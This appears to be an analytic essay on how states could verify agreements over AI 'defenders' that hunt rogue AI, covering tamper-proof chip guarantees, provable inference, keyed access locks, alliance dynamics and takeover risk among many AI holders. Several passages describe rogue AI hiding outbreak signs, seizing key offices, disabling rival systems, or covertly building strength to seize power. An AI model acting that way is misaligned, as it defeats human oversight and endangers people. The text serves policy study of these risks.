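Technology might let A prove that it was keeping an agreement without showing B anything else. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This processor could report that the chip's work complied with an agreement while keeping the details private. A stronger version would stop the chip from doing forbidden work.

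This would help with the problem that software can change after an inspection. A and B could test a defender together, and the processors could then confirm each day that A was still running the version they had tested. So that neither country has to trust chips designed by the other, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two such processors, one made by each side, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open.

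The processors would be much less useful for checking that A used its reach only against rogues. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could even detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. They suggest that states might one day train military AI to refuse to attack, and let others verify this, but they count the idea among their most speculative. They are also unsure which strikes on an enemy's territory would count as defensive. Similarly, if a defender were operating in B's data centres, its chips could confirm which model was running, but not that its target was a rogue.

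States would also have to choose between chips that only report and chips that enforce rules. If the chips only report, A can stop the reports at any time and use its defender as it likes, although B would notice and could do the same. If the chips enforce rules, A cannot leave the agreement quickly. But a state that found a flaw in the mechanism could remove the limits on its own chips while its rivals' chips were still restricted, which could give it a large and sudden advantage.

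The technology is not ready. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* judged in July 2025 that such mechanisms were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy, and Patell and Guest gave a similar estimate in February 2026. AI might speed up the design work, but the chips already in data centres lack the mechanism, and states would have to register or replace them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even a few prototypes would be useful, for instance to run model tests whose results other countries could verify. It adds that a mechanism other states only partly trust could still give them some confidence, alongside other evidence.

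A purely mathematical method has advanced further. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A could commit to one version of its defender and later prove that this version, not an altered one, produced a given decision.

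The proofs still take a great deal of computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. With the same overhead, a minute of a defender's work would take more than an hour, which is far too slow during an outbreak. A could instead record all the defender's responses and later prove a random 1% of them, which would nearly double the computation it needs. B would learn whether A had swapped the model for those responses, but not whether A had another defender that recorded nothing.

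### Promises that have to survive a change in power

B could know exactly what A is doing today and still not know what A will do in five years. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would still bind a state after it had gained a decisive lead. A would have a similar but smaller lead if its defender could enter almost any network.

One obstacle has been called the power-shift problem. A state's behaviour while its rivals can still hurt it is poor evidence of how it will behave when they cannot. Penalties that seem heavy now may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Suppose A would gain 3 points by cheating on an agreement about defenders if B missed it, and lose 9 if B noticed. B then has to catch only a quarter of violations to deter A. If better AI raises the gain to 30 and reduces the penalty to 3, B must catch 91 per cent.

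The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because having great power changes its current leaders. Suppose B is certain that A is peaceful today, but thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that A will turn hostile and stay hostile. B's confidence that A is peaceful falls to 73 per cent after three years and 66 per cent after four, just below the two-thirds B needs in order to hold back.

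These problems undermine several ways of showing good intentions. An owner can make a large sacrifice, but one that hoped to dominate its rivals would make the same sacrifice if this kept them from attacking while it was still vulnerable. In Kydd's model of trust, a dangerous owner reveals itself early if the first meeting is important enough compared with the second. When the final prize is domination, almost no earlier meeting is important enough, so a dangerous owner waits to reveal itself.

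A state can also stake its reputation on a public promise. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care much what other governments thought of it.

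They think deposits are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would lose them if it attacked a rival. A could do the same with the chips that run its defender, and the host could then cut off the defender if A misused it. But it is hard to say how large the deposit would have to be. A might also try to recover the chips by force, and it could secretly run another copy of the defender at home.

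Changes to domestic law could make a secret attack a little harder. American presidents must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress about covert action before it starts, but in some circumstances they can tell only eight congressional leaders, or explain afterwards why they gave no notice. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions, which would give more people a chance to object before a defender secretly entered foreign networks. But B would not see the notices and would have to trust Congress to stop an operation that the president wanted.

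Patell and Guest do not expect any one of these measures to be enough, but think that several together might be. They also point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs a commitment to last only until then. In the example above, B could hold back if it expected to have a comparable defender within three years, even though it would not trust A for a fourth year.

### Whether a reassuring defender could still stop a rogue

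A could go further and build a defender that was unable to enter B's machines unless certain conditions held. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that would fire only after an enemy had attacked. Similarly, A's defender could be built to enter B's machines only during an outbreak of rogue AI. But A could stage an outbreak to give its defender access, and a real rogue AI could hide the signs of an outbreak to keep the defender out. Each government would also have an incentive to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

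Simpler conditions are harder to fake. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it crosses into a particular country. Such a missile only has to detect its location. A defender could require a digital key from the owner of any machine it was about to enter. This would stop A's own government from sending the defender into B until B agreed, whereas the American government can open the locks on its own nuclear weapons.

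If B could verify the lock, this defender would be much less frightening than one with free access. It could still do a lot, because most owners want rogue AI off their machines and would usually provide the key. The main drawback would be delay. If the copies of a rogue doubled every hour and B took six hours to decide, there would be 64 times as many when the defender arrived. The two governments could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on the evidence that would justify a key, and by making each key expire after a day unless B renewed it.

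A rogue AI that knew A's defender could not enter B without permission would have good reason to move there. It might break into the office that issues the keys for entry and refuse requests in B's name. Vermeer worried that the restrictions that keep a hunter of rogue AI under control might also make it lose, and restrictions that reassure a rival carry the same risk. The more precise B's information about what the defender cannot do, the more a rogue can learn from it.

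The lock would also fail when the host is unwilling to act, which is the situation that made reach seem necessary. An emergency override would let A's defender in without B's consent, but it would also expose B to the power it feared. No verification technology can remove this conflict, because if B can keep the defender out, A cannot send it in without B's consent.

A and B could reduce the conflict by sharing the decision with other countries. Suppose five countries each held part of a key, and any four of them could send a defender into the fifth. B would no longer have a veto, but A could not act alone, and B would have the same say over an entry into A. Whether B accepted this would depend on who the other three countries were and whether it thought they would ever vote against A.

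## How the number of defenders changes the answer

If five countries hold the keys to each other's networks, A and B each have three other governments that might support them or turn against them. Additional defenders likewise bring both help and danger. Which is greater depends partly on whether there are many AI systems, many companies, many states or many citizens.

### What to count

Suppose countries A and B each have 50 million citizens with a personal AI agent, and three companies in each country supply the models. There are then 100 million agents, six companies and two governments. The number of companies limits how many agents can fail independently. The number of governments matters most for the security dilemma, because if A and B came close to war, each government could take over its companies' data centres. The 100 million agents would then become two opposing military forces.

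Models of AI competition also differ in how many competitors they include. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes only two, arguing that very few actors have the computing power and talent that superintelligence requires. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups AI labs, technology companies, universities, states and open-source communities together, and finds that their number is large and growing. It adds that this grouping is a choice and isn't evidence that they all face the same gains and losses.

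Zuckerberg and Naam hope for a balance among millions or billions of users. But users in one country have police and courts above them, and states do not. A balance among users could therefore work well for decades without showing that a balance among states would be stable.

### From two owners to twenty

In the original example, A should restrain only if it thinks B at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Now let there be *n* owners, all of them states, and suppose that a single armed owner can exploit everyone who held back. Restraint brings A 4 if all the others restrain and 0 if any of them arms, while arming brings 3 or 2. The calculation is the same as before, except that A now needs a two-thirds chance that nobody else arms. If each of the others restrains with probability *q*, independently of the rest, A should restrain when

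*q*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 2/3.

| Owners | Lowest *q* at which A restrains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

With twenty owners, even if A is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will show restraint, the chance that all nineteen will is only 13.5 per cent. On these assumptions the critics are right that more owners make an arms race more likely.

The result depends on the assumption that one armed owner ruins restraint for everyone. Suppose instead that restraint still works if up to three of the twenty owners arm. If A is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will hold back, the chance that no more than three of them arm is 88.5 per cent, which is high enough for A to hold back too. The lowest *q* at which A holds back falls from 0.98 to about 0.85.

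Owners who have given up the ability to attack others would have to contain the armed ones by other means. They could share repairs, keep backups of each other's critical systems, and cut an attacker off from their networks and trade. Their success would also depend on who the three armed owners were. Nineteen owners might easily contain three small states but be unable to contain one state with half the world's computing power.

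More owners can even make restraint safer if the number of armed owners the group can withstand grows with its size. The table gives the chance that no more than a fifth of the other owners arm.

| Owners | Each restrains with probability 0.9 | Each restrains with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 53% |
| 21 | 96% | 24% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 2% |

In a large group, the share of members that arm will probably be close to the expected share, which is a tenth in the middle column and three-tenths in the last. A group that can contain a fifth of its members is therefore safe at a tenth but overwhelmed at three-tenths. Large numbers help owners who are mostly trustworthy and harm those who are not.

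All these figures assume that owners decide independently, which they probably would not. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the suspicion that some players will arm leads others to do so. Owners also follow the same news, and a single frightening incident could make many of them arm in the same month. In the extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that all hold back and a 10 per cent chance that all arm, so A's chance of being safe is 90 per cent however many owners there are. That is much better than the 13.5 per cent for twenty owners who cannot absorb any of the others arming, but worse than the 99.9 per cent for 101 owners who can absorb a fifth of the others arming.

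The AI systems may not be independent either. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the properties that make AI systems safe or unsafe can be correlated even if their developers do not coordinate. Twenty defenders trained similarly might all miss the same rogue AI.

### Two great powers or many

States form alliances, so twenty owners of AI systems may behave like two. International relations scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether the world is safer with two great powers or with several.

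In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that wars become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rises above two. When there are only two camps, every dispute is between the same opponents. With more powers, an enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each state also has to divide its attention. Likewise, an owner with nineteen others to watch can give each about 5 per cent of its attention on average, so it is less likely to match every step one of them takes.

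The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued instead that having more great powers leads to miscalculation. When there are several powers, it is unclear who threatens whom and who will deal with a new danger. An aggressor can hope, as Hitler did, that the others will not unite in time. When there are only two, each knows whom to watch, and neither can expect anyone else to respond. They may overreact, but Waltz considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation, since at worst it would lead to unnecessary arms and perhaps limited wars.

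Two dominant powers can also restrain their allies. In 1956 Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the attack and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because its security did not depend on Britain's or France's. Germany could not restrain Austria-Hungary in the same way in 1914 because it could not risk losing its main ally.

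*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) adds that a world of several great powers has too many to draw clear lines between friends and enemies, but "too few to keep the effects of defection low". Waltz had small numbers such as five in mind. His remark fits the calculation above, in which the problem is groups that cannot withstand a few defections, but it leaves open whether a much larger group could withstand them.

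The two sides may be less opposed than they seem. Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separates two things that both sides called bipolarity: the concentration of power in two states, and the grouping of states into two hostile alliances. It compares both with the record of wars among major powers from 1816 to 1965. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when states formed two tight blocs. The nineteenth-century evidence seemed to contradict this second finding, and so few major powers existed at any time that neither correlation proves much.

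If the pattern holds for AI, the safest arrangement would be two leading owners, each with few firm allies, and many neutral countries. Wayman notes that neutral states can offer a meeting place, mediate or arbitrate. A neutral country could also examine the evidence that a system in B was rogue, and perhaps send in its own defender, which would frighten B less than one from A would. If every country with a capable defender belonged to A's bloc or B's, nobody could do this.

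More recent work has not settled the dispute. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) found little evidence that a world of several powers is worse for American interests than the alternatives. By contrast, when *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language models play a repeated security-dilemma game, adding players raised the share of games with conflict to 81.3 per cent. Giving the game a fixed end raised it to 100 per cent. Language models were trained on much international relations theory and may be reproducing it, so the result is weak evidence about governments. The result would matter more if governments started to take advice from such models.

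### Passing the buck and being dragged in

States that need allies can make two opposite mistakes. They can leave a threat for others to deal with (buck-passing), or follow a reckless ally into a war because its defeat would endanger them (chain-ganging). In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) tried to explain why Europe's powers chain-ganged before the First World War and passed the buck before the Second.

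Their answer is what leaders believe about the offence-defence balance. In 1914 leaders expected attacks to succeed quickly and thought an ally might fall within weeks, so each state promised immediate help almost regardless of how the quarrel had started. By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and expected any attacker to get stuck, so they thought they could safely let others fight first. When Hitler's troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead.

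Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong. Defence had the advantage in 1914, and conditions were much better for attackers by the end of the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders had relied too heavily on lessons from the previous war.

*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the logic of the chain-ganging theory is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it. The argument that states passed the buck before the Second World War does not depend on whether this criticism is right, and buck-passing is also the more obvious danger with rogue AI.

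If owners trust their hardening, each has less reason to fear the others' defenders, but also less reason to help remove a rogue from somebody else's machines. A country whose own networks are secure may wait for its neighbours to pay for the work and take the blame if it goes wrong. Good hardening can prevent an arms race and still leave a rogue running. An incident in which hardening worked well, like the one at Hugging Face, might encourage owners to rely on it against a much more capable system.

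Owners who distrust the hardening of their own systems are more likely to be drawn into their allies' conflicts. Suppose A's ally C sends its defender into B without asking A, and B retaliates by disabling C's power grid. If A relies on C's data centres, it may have to join the conflict, even though it thought the operation foolish. Under Waltz's argument, A would be freer to refuse if it were strong enough to do without C.

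### One strong defender or no weak one

How much buck-passing matters depends on whether stopping a rogue takes every owner or only one. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) studied public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount provided was the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer described two other rules. The amount of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people attempt something the whole community needs and one success is enough.

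Stopping a rogue AI involves both best-shot and weakest-link tasks. Finding a way to recognise it is a best-shot task, because the first owner to succeed can tell the rest. Denying it a place to run is a weakest-link task if each owner clears only its own machines, because the AI can keep running on the machines of any owner who refuses. If one defender could enter any network, denying the AI a place to run would become a best-shot task too.

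Suppose each owner has a 30 per cent chance of being able to build a defender that can remove the rogue everywhere, and a 95 per cent chance of being willing and able to clear its own machines.

| Owners | At least one can remove the rogue everywhere | All of them clear their own machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 36% |

Adding more owners of AI systems helps if defenders can act beyond their own systems, but does harm if they only harden those systems against attack. The optimists' belief in numbers therefore fits a world where owners arm themselves better than it fits one where they show restraint, although most of the optimists' examples involve hardening.

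Varian found a similar pattern in computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. When reliability depends on everyone's total effort, a system becomes more reliable as more people with different costs work on it, because the total depends on the person who gains most from reliability relative to their cost. Adding people makes a system less reliable when it depends on whoever makes the least effort, since that is the person who gains least relative to their cost.

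Laws can correct some of this. Varian shows that a court can make everyone in a weakest-link system take proper care by setting a standard and making anyone who falls below it pay for the damage. A government could hold the companies that run its data centres liable in this way. Nobody can do the same to states, so a rogue AI is safer in a country that tolerates it than at a company that tolerates it.

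People's incentives partly offset the arithmetic. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the usual rule, contributions fall further short of what is needed under the best-shot rule and less short under the weakest-link rule. People who neglect their own link suffer when the chain breaks, but those who leave the best shot to others may lose nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule explained why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Owners might cooperate in the same way once an outbreak of rogue AI threatened all of them, but only if every owner wanted the rogue gone.

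Real cases often lie between the extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses goods for which the smallest or largest contribution matters most but the others still count, such as the control of computer viruses. If nineteen of twenty owners clear the rogue from their machines, it survives but has much less computing power.

Any owner with reach can act alone, and one mistaken attack may be enough to start a conflict. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse: the more well-meaning people can each take a step without consulting the others, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly think it a good idea. Suppose twenty owners with reach each have a 3 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless system in B to be rogue. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them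 attacks it is 46 per cent. Requiring three of them to agree before anyone acted would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent.

### Whether several AI systems would survive

The first AI system powerful enough to disable all the others might do so before they could resist. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one such system or several would survive. They consider AI systems that act on their own and seek power, not defenders that follow an owner's wishes.

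In their simplest model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time. The attack time, *AT*, is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack. The defence time, *DT*, is how long the second needs to protect itself, and the lag, *LT*, is how far the second is behind the first. The first AI ends up alone when

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI is still under development when the first one strikes. The first AI also wins whenever defence takes longer than attack, even if there is no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that the lag is fairly likely to be longer than the attack time, and that defence is fairly likely to be slower than attack. If they are right, the comparable systems that balance-of-power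 optimists rely on might not last long.

The best reply is that more rivals make it harder for any one of them to win. The first AI has to beat all the others and divide its resources among the attacks. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is 66 per cent with four rivals and only 13.5 per cent with nineteen. Having twenty owners therefore makes conquest difficult for the same reason that it makes restraint difficult. More projects will probably also shorten the lag, and an AI that is not sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. People can also give later systems a head start by using AI to find and repair flaws in advance.

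This reply assumes that no single flaw would let the attacker into all its rivals at once. It also shows only that several systems might survive, not that people would be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several survivors would usually be better for humanity than one. If one AI in ten shared human values, a single survivor would have a one-in-ten chance of sharing them, while a large population would almost certainly include some systems that did. But they warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war among the systems. They also accept that more projects make it harder to avoid building dangerous AI or to disable it in time, so encouraging more projects may not make people safer overall.

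### More holders and more attempts

Even if many systems survive and all of them obey their owners, one of the owners might try to take over the world. Seth Herd, who studies AI alignment, expects the first artificial general intelligences to take orders from the people in charge of them, and doubts that those people will stop others from building more. More and more people would then control an AI that can improve itself. Sooner or later, Herd fears, one of them would order an AI to hide, build up its strength (perhaps in underground factories), and seize power. Whoever attacked first and most ruthlessly would probably win.

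If each holder had a 1 per cent chance of trying this in any year, the chance of at least one attempt within ten years would be about 39 per cent with five holders and over 99 per cent with fifty. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely.

However, an attempt can fail, and each additional holder is also another opponent. Suppose an attacker must beat all the others and has an 80 per cent chance of beating each one, with each outcome independent of the rest.

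| Holders | Expected attempts per century | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected takeovers per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.4% | 0.3 |

The risk of a takeover is greatest with around five holders. With more than that, it falls because the chance that an attempt succeeds shrinks faster than the number of attempts grows. So Herd could be right to fear that one holder will eventually attempt a takeover, even if a large group is the hardest to conquer.

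Herd's argument also has some tension in it. If the first to attack usually wins, a responsible owner could use the same advantage to stop everyone else from building such systems. If stopping them is too hard, a takeover should be hard too. Prevention could still be too hard for responsible owners while a takeover is feasible for a ruthless one if the attack would kill many people, because only the responsible owners would hesitate.

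The reply to Herd works only if the others survive the first attack and know whom to resist. Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make wars less likely by making their consequences worse, while Scott Sagan, in their joint book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. Waltz's argument depends on each state being able to punish an attacker. An AI that hid until it could disable all its rivals at once would leave no rival able to punish it. In the table, its chance of success would then be the same with twenty holders as with two, so the danger would grow with every new holder.

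Failed attempts could also be terrible. Twenty holders would make twenty attempts in a century, and even a failed one might involve a pathogen or provoke a nuclear war. Most of Herd's hope therefore depends on the first few governments agreeing to stop the spread and share the benefits. They could inspect each other more easily, since three owners form only three pairs and twenty form 190. But if one of three defenders went rogue, only two would be left to stop it, and their owners would have to trust each other enough to let them try.
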